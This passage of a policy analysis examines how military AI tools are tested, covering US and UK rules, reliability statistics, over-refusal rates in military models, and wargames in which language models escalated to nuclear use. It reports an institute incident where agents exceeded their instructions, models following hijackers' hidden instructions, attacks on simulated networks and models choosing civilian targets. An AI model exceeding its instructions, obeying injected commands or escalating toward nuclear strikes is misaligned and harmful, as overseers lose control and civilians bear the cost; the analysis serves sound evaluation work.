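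The two articles also differ on whether capability or permitted use should define autonomy. CSIS would include any agent that is "capable of" selecting and engaging targets. Just Security says autonomy also depends on the choice to let a weapon act on its own. Its example is Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although the operator still has to approve each attack. The Altius might need a senior review now under CSIS's wording, whereas under the narrower approach it would need one when the military decided to stop requiring the operator's approval.

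A rule based on capability is harder to evade, because a change of settings during a war can remove the operator's approval, but a rule based on permitted use avoids reviewing functions that nobody plans to switch on. The Just Security article recognises that AI increasingly affects decisions before and after a weapon fires, and calls for the Pentagon to say where such systems belong. But neither article shows that labelling a target-ranking tool an "autonomous weapon" is the best way to get it tested. The Pentagon could instead require independent operational testing for any software whose errors could lead to an unlawful strike, whether or not a person approves the target.

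### The 2026 defence authorisation act

The U.S. Congress took an approach closer to this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the Pentagon to set up a team to build one assessment framework for the AI models the department uses. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also create a process for approving uses and match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so a model could face lighter tests for drafting travel requests than for ranking targets.

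The secretary must then use the framework to assess every "major" AI system. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and affect an information system that is either in the government's high-impact security category or would do serious harm if compromised. Software in operational use for military planning can qualify, whether or not anyone calls it a weapon, so the definition would cover a widely used targeting tool. A tool that a special operations unit of 60 people used to choose targets would fall below the user threshold. Basumallik and colleagues also criticise the threshold on these grounds, noting that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

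Congress left most of the difficult choices to the team. It set no minimum level of performance and did not define "use case-based risk". It put the head of the AI office in charge, and the listed members are mainly technology and acquisition officials, so the people who promote and buy AI will have most of the say over how the department assesses it. The list does not include the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, though the secretary can add members.

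The framework must include procedures for using assessments by agencies outside the Pentagon to meet its requirements. The Pentagon could therefore accept a test by a civilian institute such as CAISI as part of its evidence, and the team will have to decide which requirements such a test can satisfy.

Section 6602 encourages the intelligence agencies to reuse AI systems. Their chief information officer and chief AI officer must identify commonly used systems or functions that other agencies could repurpose, according to the Congressional Research Service, and adopt policies and contract terms that support reuse. Reuse saves money, but an agency that takes over a translation tool may work with different languages, accents and recordings, so it would need to repeat at least part of the evaluation.

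U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* requires the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer, or another official whom the Director of National Intelligence chooses, to set testing standards in proportion to risk. The standards cover performance, safety, fairness and lawfulness, among other qualities, across common uses such as translation and recognising objects in images. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computers on which agencies can test a model before they buy it. The agencies' AI policies must apply "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models run on classified systems.

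These steps are useful because a model's public score for translating news articles is weak evidence of how well it handles a poor recording of a telephone call. But the provision sets no deadline for the standards, and it does not require an agency to reject a model that does badly or to let an outsider check the results. The agencies disclose so little about their evaluations that outsiders cannot tell how much the new standards would change their practice.

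### What the Pentagon and the agencies have delivered

The 2026 act and June's Memorandum 11 set a series of deadlines. Several had passed by early December 2026 without any apparent public result.

| Requirement | Source | Deadline | Apparent public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team to build the assessment framework | Section 1533 | 1 June 2026 | None |
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | Memorandum 11 | About 3 September 2026 | None |
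| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | Memorandum 11 | About 3 September 2026 | None |
| Standard methods for test and evaluation | Memorandum 11 | About 3 October 2026 | None |
| Joint strategy for AI risk and assurance | Memorandum 11 | About 3 October 2026 | None |
| Offices to lead on particular uses of AI | Section 1533 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Completed assessment framework | Section 1533 | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
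| Assessment of all major AI systems | Section 1533 | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |

Officials may have met their deadlines without publishing a document. Section 1533 requires a briefing to congressional committees within 30 days of each step, but the briefing need not be public. Under an earlier act, the Pentagon must also brief Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Memorandum 11 allows the test methods to stay secret. The lack of a public replacement for the directive is more surprising, since the Pentagon published both the 2012 and the 2023 versions. Unless there is an unpublished replacement, the 2023 version remains in force.

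The two sets of deadlines are also poorly matched. Memorandum 11 gave officials 120 days to update their procurement processes so that they could bring in the most advanced models rapidly, but the framework for assessing those models is not due until June 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone would coordinate the two. In a January 2026 Pentagon memo, Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the new models arrive before the framework, programmes will have to rely on their existing tests, and it may be hard to impose stricter ones later on tools that thousands of people already use.

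### The 2027 defence bill

Congress has not passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, so it has no effect yet. On 17 November 2026 the House and Senate still had to negotiate a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the bill for the autonomous warfare command as uncertain.

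The House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the new policy would have to include ways to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and stop an attack. It covers systems "enabled" by AI as well as autonomous ones, so it could apply to some decision-support software.

The Senate version is more detailed. According to NOTUS, it would put some of Directive 3000.09's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. It would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". That would extend the directive's central standard to planning software, but the bill does not define which levels are appropriate, so it is unclear whether an officer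 with 18 seconds per target would meet the standard.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He still favoured a law that made human decisions central to the use of force. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them. Testing requirements may need less frequent revision than definitions, because it makes sense to test almost any technology in realistic conditions with real users.

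### The Ministry of Defence

Britain relies more heavily on its defence ministry's internal rules. The main document for AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, whose first part the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies across the ministry and the armed forces, and its scope is broader than Directive 3000.09's because it includes decision-support software and office tools as well as weapons. It covers a tool that ranks targets even if a person makes the final decision.

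JSP 936 covers AI systems from planning and requirements through testing to use. Teams must consider the people who will work with the AI as well as the model, assess ethical risks, and produce evidence that the system is safe, secure and reliable enough for its purpose. Defence organisations can approve lower-risk projects themselves, but the highest-risk projects need approval from the ministry's leadership, including ministers. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees how it applies the ministry's ethical principles.

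That officer works outside the project team but for an organisation that may want the system. Britain has no counterpart to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who must by law report to Congress on whether weapons tests were adequate. Parliamentary committees and the National Audit Office can examine defence projects, but they do not approve test plans.

Weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges the United Kingdom, as a party, to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. British military lawyers at the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out these reviews at stages during a weapon's purchase. They work outside the project team, but the ministry does not normally publish their conclusions. The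 United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own policies require legal reviews.

The phrase "means or method of warfare" could cover software that helps to choose targets, even if it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. A tool that only condensed supply reports would probably fall outside it. For many systems between these two, the answer depends on how a headquarters uses them. A tool that lawyers did not need to review when the ministry bought it might need a review once officers began using it to select targets.

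The defence laboratory Dstl, UK AISI's partner in research on misuse, also helps the Ministry of Defence test its own systems by developing methods for checking AI and running trials with the armed forces. In April 2023 Dstl organised a trial at Upavon in Wiltshire in which British, American and Australian AI models running on a swarm of drones detected and tracked military vehicles. The three countries' teams exchanged models and retrained them while the drones were flying. Retraining in flight would help soldiers keep up with a changing enemy, but the model in use at the end of a mission may differ from the one that testers examined at the start.

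Dstl is independent of individual projects but is part of the ministry, and its advice does not replace the approvals under JSP 936. A system's suppliers and the units that will use it also do much of the testing, often on ranges that the defence company QinetiQ operates for the ministry. Neither the ministry nor Dstl routinely publishes how particular AI systems performed.

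## Why a capability test does not show that a system is fit for military use

By June 2027 the Pentagon must have procedures for using other agencies' tests in its own assessments of AI models. Suppose a headquarters wants a model to rank possible targets, and an official points out that a civilian institute has already tested it. The official might argue that the model can surely rank targets because it solved harder problems in the institute's tests, and that the military can safely use it because the institute checked it for national security risks.

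A misuse test does not show whether a model is fit for use in a military headquarters. Misuse testers want to know whether a model can succeed at all when skilled people push it as far as they can, while a headquarters needs to know how often it will fail in ordinary use. A model that gives attackers no help may still mislead the officers who rely on it.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

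OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The estimate is 30%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, the model would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and if it were 65%, about the same chance of succeeding three times or fewer.

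Other methods give somewhat different limits, but their intervals are also very wide. The usual shortcut, which assumes that results follow a bell curve, gives 2% to 58%, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) showed that such intervals are unreliable for small tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results, which here gives 11% to 60%.

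The uncertainty hardly matters to someone defending a network. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An attacker who makes ten attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, succeeds at least once about 97% of the time. With a 7% chance per attempt, the odds are still slightly better than even.

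A staff officer may use a model for ten tasks in a row and need all ten to be right. If the model has a chance *p* of getting each task right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *k* tasks right is *p*ᵏ. For ten tasks at 30%, that is about six in a million.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | Practically zero |
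| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 65% | More than 99.99% | 1.3% |
| 90% | Practically certain | 35% |
| 99% | Practically certain | 90% |

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the first of these calculations to measure capability and the second to measure reliability. Models can rank very differently on the two. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of completing a task all 20 times averaged 18%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found a similar gap in programming, where agents' scores were a third to a half as high when they had to succeed in all three runs instead of just one.

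OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did better in the business experiment than its average success rate of 58% suggests. If it had had a 58% chance of success on every task, it would almost never have managed 20 successes in a row, but its estimated chance of doing so was 47%. Its successes must therefore have been concentrated in tasks that it completed nearly every time. An organisation that knew which tasks those were could use the model only for them. None of the tasks were military, so a headquarters would have to repeat the experiment with its own tasks.

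### How many trials reliability takes

Suppose the headquarters requires a tool to be right at least 90% of the time, and testers plan a series of trials in which they will accept no failures. If the tool's true reliability were only *R*, it would still get through *n* trials without a failure with probability *R*ⁿ. To be confident at level *C* that the tool is better than that, the testers need enough trials to push this probability down to 1 − *C*. The number of trials is therefore

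n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

| Reliability to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

One failure raises the number of trials needed to 46 for 90% reliability and 473 for 99%. The testers should decide before they start how many failures they will accept. If a model completed UK AISI's network attack in ten out of ten attempts, the same formula would give a demonstrated reliability of only about 74%.

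The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers take 299 pictures from a video of one lorry on one afternoon, a recognition program that can identify that lorry will probably get them all right, and the testers will learn little more than they would from a single picture. Similarly, testers who ask a language model the same question 299 times learn how much its answer varies, but not how it handles other questions. The runs can also affect each other, as they did in UK AISI's July 2026 incident.

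The trials must also represent the conditions of use, which is harder to arrange in war than in most other fields. A company can test an invoice-sorting tool on a random sample of last year's invoices. No such sample exists for an army's next war, and the enemy will look for the conditions in which the army's system fails. If testers ran all 299 trials in clear desert weather, they would learn very little about how the system performs in fog.

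Misuse testers try to elicit a model's best performance, so they deliberately choose unrepresentative conditions. Their success rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model will succeed for a tired officer who asks one hurried question.

### A hypothetical example with rare targets

Most of a tool's alarms can be false even when its error rate is well established. Suppose a tool examines 10,000 objects in surveillance images, of which 100 are valid targets. With a sensitivity of 95%, it flags 95 of the targets. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 5% of the other 9,900 objects, which adds 495 false alarms.

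| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 objects on the tool's list (16%) are valid targets. The other 495 could be farm vehicles, ambulances or empty lorries.

A tester could easily miss this by using images with equal numbers of targets and other objects, because 95% of the objects the tool flagged would then be valid targets. Only the proportion of real targets differs between the two cases. An evaluator therefore needs to know how common targets are where the headquarters will use the tool, which cannot be learned from testing the model alone.

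Higher specificity would make the tool's list much more accurate. At 99%, the tool would wrongly flag 99 objects, and about half of its list would be valid. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about ten, and roughly nine in ten entries would be valid. But by the formula above, testers would need 2,995 non-targets in a row without a false alarm to show a specificity of 99.9% with 95% confidence.

The tool could still be useful at 95%. It has reduced 10,000 objects to 590 and missed only five targets, which would save analysts a lot of time if they then checked each remaining object against other sources. Using the same list to choose what to attack would be disastrous. Whether the tool is good enough depends on how the list is used, so the headquarters has to evaluate the whole procedure.

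### When a refusal is the failure

A misuse test can count a refusal as a success, but refusals can also make a tool useless to a soldier with a legitimate question, and some models often refuse such questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 31 public and 3 military models on questions developed by US Army and special forces veterans. Outright refusal rates were as high as 98.2%, and rates of evasive answers ranged from 0% to 21.3%. Evaluators therefore need separate refusal rates for legitimate requests and for requests the model should decline, because a single overall rate cannot distinguish a model with good judgement from one that avoids the subject of war altogether.

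A poisoner and an army medic could type the same question about how a nerve agent affects breathing, and a public chatbot has little except the words to tell them apart. A military network can check who is logged in, so an agency may reasonably want a model that refuses less there. But once the developer has reduced the refusals, the civilian institute's findings about the original safeguards no longer apply to the model. The agency also has to consider what a disloyal employee, or a spy with a stolen password, could get from it.

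Safeguards that stop a model from answering technical questions about weapons may not stop it from answering strategic ones, or from recommending that a state use a weapon. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among courses of action in crises, and some of the options included using nuclear weapons. The model with the most missing answers, GLM-4.7, refused outright in only 5 of its 47,570 responses.

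*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models for both accuracy and refusal on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules. It reported critical gaps for military applications. An agency that looked only at refusals might prefer a model that always guesses, but a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, unlike one who gets a confident wrong answer.

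### Changes between the test and the field

The model a military headquarters uses may differ from the one the institute tested. A contractor may train it further on military documents, compress it to fit a smaller computer, or add standing instructions before every request. Each change can make the model better or worse, and usually nobody can tell which without testing it again.

*SALUTE* (2026) compared a language model adapted for defence with two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small general model. The adapted model did better on all eight tasks, which covered military doctrine and news. The same researchers built the model and the test, so the size of the improvement may not hold elsewhere. Still, someone who had seen only the general model's scores would have underestimated the adapted one. The results also don't show whether the training affected anything the researchers did not measure,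 such as resistance to malicious instructions.

Hardware can matter as much as training. *WARBENCH* (2026), a test of nine models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945, warns that a model that scores well in a data centre with perfect information may fail badly on field equipment in combat. Closed models consistently did better than open-weight ones in the test. A unit that has lost its connection may have to run a smaller open-weight model on its own computers, so it cannot rely on the best model's score.

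How far a model's mistake spreads also depends on its permissions in other systems, which a civilian tester never saw. If the model can only read a target database, an officer may notice a mistaken sentence in its summary. If it can also write to the database, the same mistake could change a location that another unit will use an hour later, though it might happen no more often.

### How people use the output

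Most proposals for military AI have a person review the system's output before an attack. In the hypothetical example, an officer would check the 590 flagged objects. If the officer approved all 95 valid targets and caught 90% of the 495 false alarms, about 50 false alarms would get through, and about a third of the approved list would still be wrong. To make 95% of the approved objects valid, the officer would have to catch 99% of the false alarms. At the 18 seconds per object in the earlier example, checking all 590 would take almost three hours without a break.

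Whether a person can do this depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People may act on its bad advice, or miss a danger because it raised no alarm. Better models may make this bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research in which people made more of these mistakes with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Some of the benefit of a model's higher test score could therefore be lost if its users stop checking its output.

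People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. Training officers only to distrust computers would not have prevented this mistake.

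In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 236 cadets training to be officers at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet tried to identify a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust than 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education.

This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about a headquarters at war. The cadets were volunteers answering a survey that typically took 12 minutes, with no commander waiting for an answer, and 55% of those contacted did not complete it. The researchers also could not prove that military education caused the difference. A better test would plant known errors in the tool's output and count how many officers from the headquarters caught in the middle of a long shift.

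Kahn and colleagues cite research in which 20 people in an American unit, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. With the smaller staff, far fewer people handle each target and have a chance to notice that something is wrong.

### Whether an attack is lawful

The hypothetical tool treats "valid target" as a fixed label, like the make of a vehicle. In law, whether a target is valid is a judgement about a particular attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the main rules: in each attack, the attacker must distinguish military objectives from civilians, satisfy the rule of proportionality, and take all feasible precautions. Under proportionality, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects.

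A program's score for recognising enemy radar vehicles does not measure whether attacking one would be lawful. An attack on a correctly identified vehicle may be lawful in an empty field. If the crew parks it beside a hospital, the program's answer stays the same, but the commander has to consider the patients, whether a smaller weapon would be enough, and whether waiting until night would reduce the harm. The military value of destroying the radar may also change from one day to the next, for instance if friendly aircraft no longer need to cross the area.

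Testers can try to measure some legal judgements in simulations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested general-purpose language models in simulated conflicts and recorded how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets and how much civilian harm they tolerated. Every model broke the rule of distinction by targeting civilian objects, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. This is good evidence that a general model needs strict controls before any use in targeting. However, the paper presents the work as a proof of concept, and the rates would not apply to a system with different instructions, data and legal review.

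A model that never chose a civilian object in such a simulation would have met only part of the legal requirements. It could still misjudge proportionality or rely on an outdated map. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports wide agreement in international and national discussions on the need for something like "context-appropriate human judgment". The context includes facts that become known minutes before an attack, which no one could have put in a test months earlier.

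### Experiments on military decisions

Researchers have also tested how models behave when advising or leading a state in a crisis. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each lead an invented nation. In each of 14 turns, the leaders chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

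All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. In the scenario without an initial conflict, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, none of GPT-4's, and about 7% of GPT-4-Base's. GPT-4-Base lacks the training that makes a model safer and better at following instructions. These models are now old, and Rivera and colleagues described the work as an illustration rather than a full assessment of the risks. The large difference between GPT-4 and its base version still matters for military buyers, because it shows that further training can greatly change a model's choices.

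In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever made even a small concession.

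Time pressure seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An evaluator who tested it only without a deadline might have called it cautious. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

The rules of the game also influenced the results. A side gained territory when it chose a more severe action than its opponent, so escalation was often a way to win. An accident rule also sometimes replaced a leader's choice with a more severe one. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

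Claude never reached all-out war in the 14 times it led a side, counting both sides of a game against itself, but this is only weak reassurance. Even if those 14 were independent, zero cases in 14 is consistent with a rate of up to about 19% per game at 95% confidence. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

Benchmarks with fixed questions give researchers far more data but are less realistic. CSIS and Scale AI have built two. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier one in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. They wrote 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then varied the countries to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The differences between models in the other three areas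 were not statistically significant.

The scores depended partly on which answers a model could choose from. Gemini 1.5 Pro looked escalatory when it had to choose between force and no force, but not when it could also choose a threat. A ranking of models by aggressiveness could therefore change with the options offered. In real planning, officers write the list of options themselves or ask the model to write it.

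The newer benchmark, from August 2026, covers nuclear decisions and tests whether models give the same answer when a prompt is repeated. Jensen and colleagues turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts and put each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the rest of the scenario was the same.

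Some of the disagreement between runs may come from how the researchers ran the test. They shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows varied answers. An agency could choose a setting that gives its staff more consistent recommendations, but a small change in wording could still change them. Language also matters. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English.

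None of these experiments can show how often a fielded system would give bad advice. The CSIS benchmarks have no correct answers, so a model that recommends force more often isn't necessarily a worse adviser, and might be a better one in some crises. The experiments also didn't include human staff whose decisions the model could improve or worsen. According to Jensen and colleagues, an earlier study of a simulated US–China crisis compared models with national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive. But that study didn't test the most likely arrangement, in which experts read the model's advice and then decide.

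The simulations also leave out the fear, fatigue and office politics of a real crisis, and the private information leaders have. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no method currently exists to verify whether a model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. The experiments do show convincingly that the same model can behave very differently when the deadline, country or wording changes, so evaluators should vary all three when they test a planning tool.

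### What a capability test can contribute

Some results from civilian institutes are useful to a military evaluator, especially those that reveal a weakness. One successful attack shows that a model can follow an attacker's hidden instructions, while it takes hundreds of trials to show that it almost never does. CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek's R1-0528 would matter especially to an intelligence agency, whose tools read messages that adversaries wrote. The agency would know which attack to try first, though it might be able to block that attack with extra controls.

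Evidence that an agent exceeds its instructions is useful for the same reason. UK AISI's July 2026 incident gives a military evaluator grounds to test what an agent does when it cannot finish a task by permitted means. The rate at which agents exceeded their instructions in UK AISI's runs may not hold in other conditions, so the evaluator should not rely on it. But the incident justifies limiting an agent's permissions until the military has its own results.

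A failure under strong elicitation can also save an agency time. If experts with good tools and a large budget cannot get a model to do a task, an officer with less time and fewer tools is unlikely to manage it. This holds only if the institute gave the model at least as much help as the fielded system would, and CAISI's fixed budgets probably understate what some models can do. After no successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, but a headquarters that needs 99% reliability can already rule the model out.

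Such a limit applies only to the version tested, as the two versions of Mythos Preview showed on UK AISI's industrial range. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a model's success rate over repeated attempts does not predict or limit what it can do after more training.

Civilian testers could make their results more useful to military evaluators with little extra work by releasing, where secrecy allows, the outcome of every attempt on every task. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, an evaluator can estimate a 53% chance that at least one of two further attempts will succeed, which is useful for planning a defence against the model, and a 7% chance that both will, which is useful for deciding whether to depend on it.

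## What was tested when commercial models entered classified networks

Civilian institutes have tested some versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, for what they could help people do, and the Pentagon has tested others before using them in its own systems. The Pentagon seldom reveals anything about such tests. But in March 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon after it barred the company from defence work, and in August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described part of the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

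### From the first contracts to the ban

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Before Anthropic could support classified projects, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance. These checks assessed whether the company could protect secrets, so they could not show whether Claude would summarise an intelligence report accurately.

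| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorise Claude for sensitive unclassified data |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon's AI office gives Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | In talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause in all Pentagon contracts for AI services |
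| 27 February 2026 | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; OpenAI announces its own Pentagon deal |
| 3 March 2026 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| Late August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok, the models of OpenAI and xAI, join GenAI.mil |
| 10 September 2026 | The Pentagon says that about 90% of its classified work has moved from Claude to other models |

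The September estimate came from Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who had also negotiated with Anthropic. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company, and he expected to finish the move by the end of September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

On 20 November CNBC asked him whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," nor for the things Anthropic refused to do, which does not rule out other uses.

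### Confirmed and reported use in operations

Official statements confirm that the US military used Claude in operations but don't name them. In an April order, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that the Pentagon had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Michael wrote in a March memo that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology in "our warfighting systems" during active operations. He told reporters in September that the Pentagon had moved its Maven work to other models months earlier, which confirms that Claude had been part of Maven, a system that helps staff identify targets.

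Claims that Claude was used in particular operations come from press reports. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. CNBC reported that Claude supported US operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks collapsed. NOTUS wrote that Claude "reportedly" helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war.

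"Helped orchestrate" could describe very different jobs that would need different tests, and the reports do not establish which one Claude did. If it condensed messages about fuel and ammunition, a mistake might have delayed a flight, but if it ranked targets, a mistake could have killed people in the wrong building.

### What each evaluator tested

The fullest account of the Pentagon's testing comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business. According to his declaration, the Pentagon and the companies that host Claude test every new Claude model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They check the model's security, give it prompts that imitate real uses, and compare its responses with people's responses and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback. Ramasamy works for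 one side of the lawsuit, but the government's lawyers also relied on his description, so it is probably accurate.

| Evaluator | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Ran Claude Opus 4 on benchmarks that included cyber and software tasks, to compare it with Chinese models | These results are for Opus 4, not Claude Gov |
| UK AISI | Had Claude Opus 4.6 attack a simulated company network, where it completed 16 of 32 steps on average | These results are for Opus 4.6, not Claude Gov |
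| Anthropic | Concluded from its training and testing that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Undisclosed: test results for either use |
| The Pentagon and hosting companies, testing the model | Security tests, and prompts that imitate real uses | Undisclosed: the prompts, the scores and the score needed to pass |
| The Pentagon, testing a whole system | Undisclosed | Undisclosed: any test of Maven with Claude, its real data and its users |

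Tests may have taken place even where none were disclosed. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide how well a targeting system works, and a unit could have practised with Claude in Maven for months without telling anyone outside.

The Pentagon's test included prompts that imitated real uses, which made it more relevant to the Pentagon's work than a misuse test would be. But the test Ramasamy described covered only the model, so it could not reveal problems with Maven's data or with how officers used the output.

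The civilian results are also a poor guide to Claude Gov because its safeguards are different. The commercial version's monitoring can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov's only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. The terms for military users were looser too, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic can't check Claude Gov's performance by watching how the military uses it, because it sees neither the prompts nor the risk scores. If Claude Gov confused two similar place names every week, Anthropic would find out only if the Pentagon or a contractor reported it.

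According to Lin, Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude Gov model in place and has to train a new one to replace it. This helps evaluators because a test result stays valid for the deployed model, although the data and conditions around it may change.

#### Mythos and the NSA

The civilian tests of Anthropic's Mythos model are closer to its likely government use. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems, news reports cited by Lin indicated that the NSA had begun deploying Mythos. Mythos Preview sometimes completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. That test is useful for an agency that wants to find weaknesses in networks, whether to attack or defend them.

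The NSA would also want to know how many false leads the model produces and whether it stays within the systems it has permission to probe. The agency has not disclosed its own tests of Mythos. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it can find and patch cyber vulnerabilities.

#### The replacements

The Pentagon has published even less about how it tested the models that replaced Claude. On 5 March its chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Michael said that by September Maven had been running on other models for months. The Pentagon would have needed to test at least the new models, and preferably all of Maven running on them, and it may have done both.

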